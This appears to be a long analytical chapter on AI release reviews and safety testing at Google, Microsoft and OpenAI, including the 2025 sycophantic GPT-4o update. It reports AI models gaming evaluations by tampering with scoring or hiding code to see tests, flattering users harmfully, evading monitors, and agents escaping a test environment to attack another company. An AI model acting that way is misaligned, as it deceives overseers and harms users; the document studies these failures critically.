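Google's leaders declared a "code red" in December 2022 in response to ChatGPT. Kent Walker, the company's top lawyer, met the executives on its Advanced Technology Review Council and told them to fast-track AI projects. In a recording that The New York Times reviewed, Gennai told her staff that Walker had said, "This is the company priority". Some of the executives answered that they would maintain safety standards.

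Before launching Bard, Google asked employees to try it. One called it "a pathological liar". Another wrote that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third wrote that its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February an employee called Bard "worse than useless" in a message to an internal group and asked Google not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong.

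These comments, like most red-team results, don't show how often Bard failed. Some employees thought that Google had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Others wanted to release new technology early so that public feedback would improve it faster.

In March, two reviewers in Gennai's group submitted a risk evaluation of Bard. They believed Bard was not ready, despite its safeguards, and recommended blocking the release. Two people familiar with the process told The New York Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks.

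Gennai gave The New York Times a different account, saying she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks. Because Bard was an experiment, she said, reviewers were not supposed to say whether to proceed. In Business Insider's *Two Google employees tried to stop the company from launching Bard* (2023), she said she had passed the resulting analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who decided a limited experimental launch was appropriate. A Google representative told Business Insider that commentators and users widely recognised that the company had released Bard cautiously.

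The accounts conflict on whether the edited report was milder or more severe than the original, and outsiders would need both versions to tell. They conflict less on whether Gennai removed the recommendation, because her reply that reviewers should not have made one is closer to a reason for removing it than a denial that she did. A director can properly correct a report, since two reviewers can be wrong and the senior leaders may have known things the reviewers did not. But Gennai could have corrected the assumptions in a covering note and let the leaders read the original too.

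### What the word "experiment" changed

Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders expected the public to forgive a product's faults as long as the company called it an experiment. The label also meant that reviewers no longer decided whether a product was released. The standard for release was also falling. At a meeting in December 2022, Gennai told her group that products still had to score 100 per cent in some categories, such as child safety. For fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, she suggested that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for a launch, instead of 99.

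Google has not explained how it calculated these scores. If a score of 99 meant that one answer in 100 failed a test, a score of 80 would mean that 20 in 100 failed. If each user asked one question a day, a limited release to 100,000 people at a score of 80 would produce 20,000 failures a day, while a full release to 10 million people at 99 would produce 100,000. The limited release would do less damage in total, which is a serious argument for starting small. If the company then expanded it to 10 million people without raising the score, there would be 2 million failures a day.

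A lower standard is therefore easier to defend if it is temporary and the product must meet the normal standard before it reaches more people. Even then, each person in the experiment faces 20 times the usual risk of a bad answer. Someone who follows dangerous diving advice is in just as much danger if few others received it. Disclaimers help somewhat, and Bard's users had at least chosen to try it, unlike the woman who crossed the path of Uber's test car.

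The label also did little to control how people used the product. At a staff meeting reported by Fortune (2023), an employee asked why Google wanted to apply a language model to search when such models were poor at sticking to facts. Jack Krawczyk, who led work on Bard, answered that "Bard is not search" and described it as a creative companion, but conceded that Google could not stop people from trying to use it like search. A reviewer who assessed Bard only as a creative companion would have missed the use that worried the employee. Google soon announced that it would build generative AI into search anyway.

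### Four ways a review gate fails

The India test and the Bard launch both suggest weak review, but a remedy for one would not have worked for the other. Nobody asked the Deployment Safety Board for approval before the India test, so even an absolute veto would have gone unused. Bard's reviewers did see the product, but their opinion was not binding.

| How the gate fails | Reported example | A possible remedy |
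|---|---|---|
| Nobody consults it | Microsoft tests GPT-4 in India before the board's review | Software that will not deploy a model without a recorded approval |
| Managers read its scope narrowly | Bard's reviewers may list risks but not judge whether to release an "experiment" | Rules that depend on who can use a product, whatever the company calls it |
| Someone edits its advice on the way up | A director allegedly removes the recommendation to block Bard | Decision-makers receive the original report with any corrections attached |
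| It can only advise | Google's senior leaders decide on Bard themselves | A named reviewer can block release, and anyone who overrules the block must sign the reasons |

A single review can have several of these failures. If the two people who spoke to The New York Times were right, Bard's review had the last three. If Gennai was right that her changes made the report more accurate, the review still had a narrow scope and no power to stop the launch.

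Teams can miss a safety review by accident. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers in Beijing published an AI model and removed it hours later because they had "accidentally missed" the required safety testing, according to a report carried by Slashdot. An employee said that Microsoft's policies required the Deployment Safety Board to approve any model before publication. The researchers could evidently publish without that approval, so the rule worked only if they remembered it. A reminder would help staff who might forget the review, but only a technical lock would also stop a team that wanted to avoid it.

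Google had a related problem with Gemini, Bard's successor. A former employee interviewed for Fox Business' *Former Google employee* said that reviewers could ask the Gemini teams to test their products, but the teams could refuse. Reviewers and developers worked under different leaders, and nothing forced them to cooperate. The employee also said that promotion at Google depended on launching products. This account comes from one unnamed source, but it matches what two employees had told Bloomberg a year earlier about voluntary reviews.

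It can be reasonable to let reviewers advise on a release without the power to block it, since senior leaders have to weigh benefits and drawbacks that a risk reviewer may not see. But this relies on leaders hearing the advice in full, so editing it does more damage than it would if reviewers could block a release themselves.

### The review rules in 2025 and 2026

Google's Responsible AI Progress Report of February 2025 describes safety requirements for both models and applications. Executives with expertise in responsible AI examine the test results and remaining risks before deciding whether to launch. This process is more formal than the voluntary reviews employees described in 2023. Executives still make the decision, as they did with Bard, so much depends on whether reviewers' recommendations reach them unchanged.

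Microsoft sorts uses of AI by risk. In its submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, it distinguishes "restricted" uses, which face specific limits on development or deployment, from "sensitive" uses, which could significantly affect people's life opportunities, physical safety or human rights. A team that plans a sensitive use must notify the Office of Responsible AI and complete additional steps. Teams must also consider foreseeable uses that they did not design or test the system for. If Google had applied a similar rule to Bard, it would have covered people who used the chatbot as a search engine.

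Compulsory notification directly addresses the first kind of failure, provided that teams recognise sensitive uses. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes how specialists drew on earlier cases and consulted researchers to give product teams early guidance on new risks, particularly in healthcare and science. Early guidance can prevent the late objections that product teams resent, but it is only advice unless someone can block the launch.

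Microsoft held back Grok 4, a model from Musk's xAI, in the summer of 2025. It had been preparing to offer the model to its cloud customers when an earlier version praised Hitler. According to *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns*, Microsoft's red team tested Grok 4 throughout July, and one source described some of the early results as "very ugly". Microsoft usually made new OpenAI models available to all its customers at once, but it did not do so with Grok 4. This is some evidence that its reviews can now delay a release, though Microsoft had far less to lose by delaying another company's model than it would have had by delaying Bing in February 2023.

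## Shorter testing before model releases

Reviewers who decide whether to release a model need test results, but testers often can't produce them until the final version is ready. GPT-4, a much weaker model than those of 2026, reportedly went through six months of testing before its release in March 2023. In May 2024, OpenAI left one week for the main safety tests of GPT-4o. For later models from OpenAI and Anthropic, most of the outside testers whose schedules are public had between a few days and three weeks.

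### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how staff test new models for catastrophic risks. In 2024 it had four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act without human help. Staff rated each risk as low, medium, high or critical, and OpenAI could release a model only if every rating was medium or lower after safeguards. The GPT-4o launch was the first big chance to apply these rules.

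Three people told The Washington Post, in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal, that members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressure to rush tests to meet a deadline set by the company's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began, and the testers compressed the evaluations into one week despite employees' complaints.

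Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she acknowledged the launch had been stressful. A representative of the team that ran the tests said a week was enough to complete them but the timing was "squeezed", and that afterwards "we said, 'Let's not do it again.'" Held said the company would allow more time in future.

All three could be right about the facts. A team can run every test on its list in a week and still have no time to investigate an odd result or add a test. The party is weak evidence of carelessness, because staff expected GPT-4o to pass, but it suggests that nobody thought the results would change the release date.

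The testers had planned for a fixed date. In April their representative agreed on a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. If the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also held rehearsals and booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

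The fallback was a sensible precaution because a tester who finds a serious fault shortly before a launch is under less pressure to play it down if another version can launch instead. But the plan could work only if testers found the fault within the week and someone recognised how serious it was. The team had warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results, so the schedule shortened the review as well as the tests.

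OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024) rated the model low risk in three categories and borderline medium for persuasion. GPT-4o's articles and chatbots were more persuasive than professional human writing in three of twelve comparisons. These ratings don't suggest that OpenAI should have stopped the launch. The stronger criticism is that the launch set a bad precedent, as Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India had.

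OpenAI also did a good deal of testing outside that week. More than 100 outside red teamers worked on successive versions from early March to late June. The May release produced only text. OpenAI held back the risky new voice features, which gave testers more time without delaying the rest of the product. Testers found that the model occasionally began imitating the user's voice, and OpenAI added a filter that blocks any voice it has not approved. However, two independent organisations, METR and Apollo Research, assessed GPT-4o only after the text release. METR is a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, and Apollo Research tests models for deception.

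### The Financial Times report of April 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to assess its models. The report cited eight people familiar with the process, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one tester calling the approach "reckless". The sources blamed competition for the short testing periods. That same month, OpenAI gave itself the option of relaxing its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

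GPT-4's testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into their work, according to a person Windows Central cited. A one-week test would probably have missed them. But those testers had to work out what to look for as they went, and later teams could start from what they had learned. Six months of testing also didn't keep GPT-4 away from the public, since Microsoft had already tried an early version on users in India.

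The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* describes two further complaints in the report. OpenAI had promised to test for misuse by fine-tuning its models, or training them further on specialised material such as biology, to see what a determined attacker could get out of them. It had reportedly done this only with older, less capable models. Testers also often worked on checkpoints, intermediate versions of a model that engineers were still changing. A former technical employee called this bad practice.

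OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that no standard required fine-tuning tests. It also said that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

The o3 model, released later that month, allows a partial check of the newspaper's account. According to OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, METR's work on earlier checkpoints of the two models "spanned 15 days". *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, quotes the figure in METR's own report, "only three weeks". The two figures agree if OpenAI counted working days. METR had somewhat longer than the newspaper's "just days" suggests, but far less than six months. OpenAI gave no figures for Apollo Research or Pattern Labs, which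 tested o3's hacking skills, so other testers may well have had less time than METR.

In those three weeks, METR found that o3 tried to get a high score without doing the task as intended in about 1 per cent of attempts. On one task, making a program run faster, it tampered with the scoring in 5 out of 24 runs. METR did not think o3 posed significant catastrophic risks, but warned that outsiders can give only limited assurances about a model's safety if they test it only after training.

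Google made a major model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, available in late March 2025 but didn't publish its model card, Google's name for a system card, until mid-April. The company told TechCrunch that it considered the release experimental, a label it had also used for Bard in 2023, and that it had already done safety testing and red teaming. The delay in publishing isn't evidence that the testing was late, but people were using the model for about three weeks before outsiders could read what Google had tested.

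### How long outside testers had, to 2026

The table combines a list by the blogger miclchen with statements from OpenAI and METR. The blogger used an AI model to search for the figures and spot-checked them. The list includes only releases for which someone published the length of testing. On 1 September, METR (2026) reported its access to Claude Mythos 5.1, and three weeks later it reported the same length of access to Claude Opus 5.5.

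| Model | Release | Outside tester | Reported time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Invited experts | Recruitment began about seven months before release |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | METR, Apollo Research | None before the text release |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks |
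| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

In these figures, testing time dropped sharply between GPT-4 and the models of 2024, and has since varied with the developer, the tester and the release. OpenAI's entry in an index by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, lists the longest continuous access for any outside evaluator as between two and three weeks. Developers also test models themselves, often throughout training, so the three days an outside tester gets are only part of the total testing time.

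Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most outside evaluations. METR had half that time for an evaluation in September 2026. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) argues that testers with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they can't build new tests or repeat those that fail. But longer testing requires more supervision from the developer's staff and may delay the release. Engineers may also change the model so much in four weeks that the tested version no longer resembles the one that ships.

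Testers who are short of time depend more on the developer. METR based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few tests of its own. In June, METR had tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit on the model's abilities. To find one by testing alone, it would have needed to write more hard tasks.

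Apollo Research received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the launch. It decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop. Anthropic's decision-makers therefore had no finding from Apollo.

Outside testers also can't always speak freely about their access. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published about GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries, although METR signed off on the final text. OpenAI has said it reviews such publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and never makes payment depend on the results.

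### What more test conversations can find

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of 10,000. The chance that a single test conversation goes well is then 0.9999. The chance that they all go well is 0.9999 multiplied by itself once for each conversation, and it falls as testers hold more of them. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is the failure rate and n is the number of test conversations. With 5,000 conversations the chance is 39 per cent, and with 30,000 it is 95 per cent. If 25 testers each hold 40 conversations a day, they reach the first number in one working week and the second in six.

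The table shows how quickly the task grows as failures become rarer. The 54,000 column roughly matches the size of OpenAI's simulation for GPT-6 Astra and gives an idea of what a large automated test can find.

| True failure rate | 5,000 tests | 30,000 tests | 54,000 tests | 300,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 39% | 95% | 99.5% | Over 99.9% |
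| 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 26% | 42% | 95% |

The same formula shows how little a clean result proves. If 5,000 conversations contain no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,700 at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, which would mean about 600 failures a day on a service with a million daily conversations. After 30,000 conversations without a failure, that upper limit falls to about 100 a day. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

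The calculation assumes that test conversations are a fair sample of real ones. Skilled red teamers can do much better than the table suggests because they look for failures, but testers can do much worse if a fault appears only in conditions they never try. Bing's hostile replies tended to come late in long conversations, so a million short ones might have missed them. To compare a new version with the old one, reviewers also need to measure how common a failure is, which is much harder than seeing it once.

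### Tests that still need people or weeks

Automation greatly speeds up tests that send a model prepared prompts and score its answers. A program can hold 30,000 conversations overnight and repeat them on every new version. OpenAI tested Astra with attacker models, which sent prompts meant to overcome its refusals and adjusted them in response to its answers. It kept some of these attackers out of Astra's training to test whether Astra could also resist unfamiliar attacks. Heidecke's defence is right to the extent that a week of testing in 2025 could cover far more prompts than a week in 2022.

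A person or an automated grader still has to recognise each failure. If an automated grader misses half of the dangerous answers, the chance of catching a 1-in-10,000 fault in 30,000 conversations falls from 95 to 78 per cent. If it also wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 100, staff will have to read about 300 false alarms along with one or two real failures. At five minutes each, that takes about 25 hours, which staff can manage in a week but could easily skip on the last afternoon before release.

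Capable models can also make automated tests unreliable by cheating. When METR ran GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested the same way. In one case, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests it would face. METR's measurement depended heavily on which attempts it counted as cheating, a decision people have to make. Ordinary mistakes can also make scores wrong. Nineteen days after Astra's release, OpenAI corrected its scores on a set of health questions because staff had configured the test incorrectly.

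Expert judgement takes even longer. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes asking specialists to invent their own biological scenarios and judge how far a model's guidance would help a novice. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download, OpenAI fine-tuned it to find out the worst that an attacker could do with it. The company spent several weeks discussing its methods with outside reviewers and changed the fine-tuning process in response to their comments.

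Some tests need calendar time, which more computers cannot shorten. To measure how persuasive GPT-4o's voice was, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people and asked for their opinions again a week later, when the effect of talking to the model had almost disappeared. That follow-up alone takes as long as the whole period testers had for the Preparedness evaluations in May 2024.

Emotional dependence takes longer to study. During early tests of GPT-4o, OpenAI noticed people saying things like "This is our last day together" to the model. The company said these cases seemed harmless but that it needed to investigate what might happen over longer periods. A company that wants to know this before release has to delay the release or study a similar model that people already use.

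### The case for releasing in steps

OpenAI calls its alternative to long testing "iterative deployment", which means releasing models in steps and learning from how people use them. One argument for it is that testing often misses rare faults. If a fault appears in one conversation out of 100,000, a test of 30,000 conversations will miss it about three times out of four, but a million real conversations will contain about ten examples. Real users also bring problems, languages and misunderstandings that no tester would think of. A company that tries to find every fault before release may wait for years and still miss the important ones.

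Releasing a model to a small group first also limits the harm from faults that testers miss, especially if the company reacts quickly, and could have done so with Bard. Suppose a fault appears in one of every 10,000 conversations, each user has five conversations a day, and the company needs three days to notice the fault and withdraw the model. A first release to 10,000 people would then lead to about 15 failures, compared with about 15,000 for a release to 10 million.

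Withholding a useful product can also harm people, though they seldom know it. GPT-4o answered 89.4 per cent of one set of medical licensing questions correctly, compared with 78.2 per cent for its predecessor. If users asked 100,000 questions like these each day, a four-week delay would mean more than 300,000 additional wrong answers. The real figure would differ, because examination questions are easier to mark than patients' problems, but a delay that left people with worse medical advice could do serious harm. GPT-4o also cost software developers half as much to use and was much better in languages other than English, which mattered most to people earlier models had served badly.

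While a company tests its new model for another month, its customers go on using the old one, which may even be more dangerous. OpenAI tested how well Astra resists prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent reads. The defence's success rate rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent, so successful attacks fell from 377 to 21 in every 10,000. In the simulation with 54,000 tasks, Astra also drew about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

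Schools, courts and security teams can also adapt more easily to a series of modest improvements than to one very large one. Outside criticism improves the next version. If a careful company delays a release, its customers may move to a competitor with weaker safeguards, and the careful company won't learn about the problems they run into.

In 2026 developers staged their releases in several ways. Astra went first to a limited set of organisations and then, over several days, to paying users, according to OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the general public but kept the less restricted Mythos 5.1 for vetted users. OpenAI had begun with its own staff, and it used what it learned from monitoring them to shape its system for detecting misbehaviour by Astra outside the company.

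The argument holds only if the company notices faults quickly, it can withdraw or repair the model, and the harm done in the meantime is tolerable. The early complaint from India about Bing's chatbot shows how a company can fail to notice a fault quickly. A new model can also bring dangers that its predecessor lacked. Astra resisted attacks better than Sol, but it was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" rating for cyberattacks, and it was better at evading the company's monitors when testers told it to try.

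### Robinson's resignation and irreversible harm

David Robinson, who helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches, resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years. On 3 October 2026 he explained why in The Atlantic, writing that "the time for trial and error is over" (quoted in Reuters, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, 2026). He argued that OpenAI relied heavily on strengthening its safeguards after problems emerged, and that advanced AI needed precautions closer to those of aviation and nuclear power. In his view, a company rushing from one launch to the next was not being careful enough.

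OpenAI replied that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". Robinson's criticism is one employee's judgement, but his job gave him an unusually good view of the process. William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, had made a similar complaint about "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date.

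Aviation offers some support to both sides. Manufacturers learn from flying a new aircraft, but test pilots fly it long before passengers do, and a regulator has to certify it in between. Releasing a model to a small group of trained testers is a reasonable equivalent of a test flight. The two sides mainly disagree about how much evidence a company needs before it releases the model to the public, and whether it should make that decision alone.

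How much a company shortens testing should depend on which harms it can reverse. When a model runs on the company's own computers, the company can correct a rude tone, needless refusals or faulty reasoning for everyone at once. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users within days of releasing it. But withdrawing an update changes only future answers. The company can compensate someone who lost money because of bad advice, but it can't recover private information that strangers have copied or bring back a person who died. Withdrawing a model can also hurt users who have grown attached to it.

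Published model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, are especially hard to recall because anyone who downloaded a copy can keep using it and remove its safeguards. Similarly, if a model has taught someone how to make a weapon, a later update won't make that person forget. For harms like these, even a first release to 10,000 people may be too large, since one malicious user can be enough to cause them. Delaying a release is easier to justify for these harms than for a fault that mostly wastes people's time.

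Some serious harms now happen before a model is released. Fortune (2026) reported that in the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some training in response. It later required certain alignment tests before a new model could be used, even inside the company. These tests check whether a model stays within its instructions and security limits. Longer testing of the finished product could not have prevented the attack, which happened during development.

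Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) concludes that outside testers should work inside AI companies during development, with the same access as employees. Sam Altman promised this in September 2026, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including Apollo and METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of testers but found that the agreements gave them less access than promised.

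Apollo's pilot was to last four months, far longer than any recent test before a release. By early December, Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot's scope, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). As a result, Apollo might be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models could act against their users, or whether the company's safeguards would detect such behavior.

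## The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, to users. It flattered people, encouraged their anger and supported rash decisions. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), when one user said they had stopped their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

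The update had done well in offline evaluations and an A/B test, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had felt that something was wrong with it. OpenAI explained the decision in a post-mortem on 2 May. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation from that November, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously, because they feared losing their jobs. Neither account mentions a release date that OpenAI had to meet, so the conflict was mainly between good performance metrics and testers' worry about a problem that nobody had measured.

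### How OpenAI chose HH

Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, joined OpenAI in 2022 after working at the consumer companies Dropbox and Instacart. In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm to track how many people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Turley told the reporters that this was controversial, because colleagues who were used to judging their work by impressive demonstrations asked why usage mattered. By April 2025, the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

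For the April update, engineers trained many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes, kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety, and ran A/B tests on them. Users preferred the answers from one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees.

OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to each new model and judge its manner, which the company called a "vibe check". The Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, did this for HH. A member of the team told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH felt off. It was too inclined to prolong conversations, and it praised and agreed with users in exaggerated language.

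OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", as it put it. It launched the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". Neither account says who made the decision. Georgetown Law's brief, written by four former technology officials at US federal agencies, lists the decision-maker's identity among its open questions, along with the score an update needed to pass.

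OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already included a rule against sycophancy. But none of the tests that a new version had to pass before release measured it. Such a test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

Users complained almost at once. When one jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an older version, which took about a day so that the service would remain stable. On Tuesday, Sam Altman said the company had finished the rollback for free users and hoped to finish it for paying users later that day, Fortune reported.

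### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about a change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The article places the channel before the launch decision but does not date it.

Both statements could be literally true. A conversation on Slack isn't a formal test finding, and OpenAI acknowledged that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". But exaggerated praise and agreement are sycophancy, whatever the testers called them. If the team was using that word about HH before the launch, the post-mortem makes the team's warning sound vaguer than it was. An executive can more reasonably discount a feeling that the tone is wrong than a named fault that the company's own rules prohibit.

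The accounts also differ on what the A/B test showed. OpenAI wrote that users seemed to like the new version, while the employees added that users came back more often. The return rate was closer to the metric the company used to judge ChatGPT, which makes the decision to launch easier to understand.

OpenAI has described the cause in more than one way. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, and presented training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the company's normal practice. Days later, the post-mortem said the update had introduced these ratings as an additional signal. It also said that changes to the model's memory of past conversations and to the freshness of its data may have contributed. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects.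 The Times gave a simpler account, in which staff examined HH and found that they had given too much weight to conversations users liked. These explanations are compatible, but they suggest different repairs, and a faulty system message is much quicker to fix than a faulty training signal.

### How a thumbs-up can teach flattery

Training on user ratings is sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and users notice failures that prepared tests don't cover. But a user who asked for an opinion on a business plan may also give a thumbs-down to an accurate answer.

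In this invented example, a model can give such a user a candid reply or a flattering one. The main training signal, which rewards accurate and useful answers, gives the candid reply 0.9 and the flattering one 0.6. Users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If w is the share of the total weight that engineers give to ratings, the two replies score

candid: 0.9 × (1 − w) + 0.4 × w

flattering: 0.6 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w

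The scores are equal when w is 0.375. Above that, flattery wins.

| Weight on ratings | Candid reply | Flattering reply | Reply with the higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.60 | Candid |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.66 | Candid |
| 37.5% | 0.71 | 0.71 | Neither |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.75 | Flattering |

Over a great many conversations, a small lead for flattery can grow into a habit. An engineer who raises the weight from 35 to 40 per cent may expect a slightly friendlier model and get one that has learned to prefer flattery whenever this choice comes up. (Real replies vary by degrees, so the change would be less abrupt than in the example.)

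The example also shows how changes that pass their tests separately can fail when combined. Suppose one team gives ratings a weight of 25 per cent, and another team separately gives 20 per cent to a signal for replies that keep users talking. If the second signal favours flattery as much as ratings do, candour still scores higher when either team tests its own change. With both changes, the two signals have 45 per cent of the weight, and flattery scores 0.735 to candour's 0.675. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for the real update, saying that each change had looked beneficial individually but that together they weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

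An A/B test was poorly suited to catching this mistake because OpenAI had trained HH partly to please users, and the test measured whether it pleased them. Facebook had the same difficulty with its feed metric.

### Seventy people in 100,000

An average may hide even the users who would never have wanted a flatterer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users, but only 70 people in a test group of 100,000.

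OpenAI has not published the size of its A/B test or said whether HH increased the number of such users. Suppose that each version is tested on 100,000 people and that 60 per cent of users give the old one a thumbs-up. Suppose also that the new version doubles the number showing signs of psychosis or mania from 70 to 140, and that all 70 additional people rate it badly. The thumbs-up rate would fall from 60 to 59.93 per cent. Chance commonly produces a difference of about 0.2 percentage points between groups of this size, so nobody would notice the drop. In practice, some of these people may give the new version a thumbs-up because it agrees with them.

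Someone who counted the cases could easily see the increase. A rise from 70 to 140 would almost never happen by chance, and even a rise from 70 to 100 would happen by chance in only about one in 50 tests. But someone has to find the cases first, so the table adds a program that detects 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags one in every 200 other users.

| What staff compare | Old version | New version | Is the increase in harm clear? |
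|---|---|---|---|
| Share of thumbs-up ratings | 60.00% | 59.93% | No |
| Actual cases, if staff could find them all | 70 | 140 | Yes |
| Users flagged by the program | 556 | 611 | No |
| Flagged users whom a clinician confirms | 56 | 112 | Yes |

The false alarms hide the increase until someone reads the flagged conversations. At ten minutes each, reading them would take five clinicians about a week. That is a lot of work for a routine update, though not for a company with hundreds of millions of users. The result would still be uncertain. When OpenAI had clinicians judge whether ChatGPT's answers to distressed users were acceptable, they agreed only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. With 10,000 people in each group instead of 100,000, a rise from seven cases to 14 could easily be chance.

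In April 2025 OpenAI was not counting these cases. Its investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of distress. The company had some reason to look for them, because in March Altman and other leaders had received a series of strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Altman asked colleagues to investigate.

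OpenAI had also studied emotional attachment with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In autumn 2024, the researchers analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. A rise in daily returns could therefore come partly from people who were doing badly. The finding doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, since lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often. OpenAI acknowledged that its research on emotional reliance had not yet become part of its release process.

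### When a tester's unease should delay a launch

OpenAI had plausible reasons for its decision. The Model Behavior team had about 14 researchers in August 2025, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT’s personality*, and their taste could easily have differed from that of 500 million weekly users. A few specialists with the power to stop any update they disliked might also stop good ones. The test results were also evidence, and they came from the people the product was meant to help.

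When testers are uneasy about an update, a company can delay it and investigate before deciding whether to release it. Suppose testers are uneasy about four updates out of 20, and one of the four has a serious fault. Blocking all four would lose three good updates, and releasing all four would harm users. Holding each one for a week would add four weeks of delay in total and give staff time to find the faulty one. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, so delaying each by a week would have added only five weeks in total.

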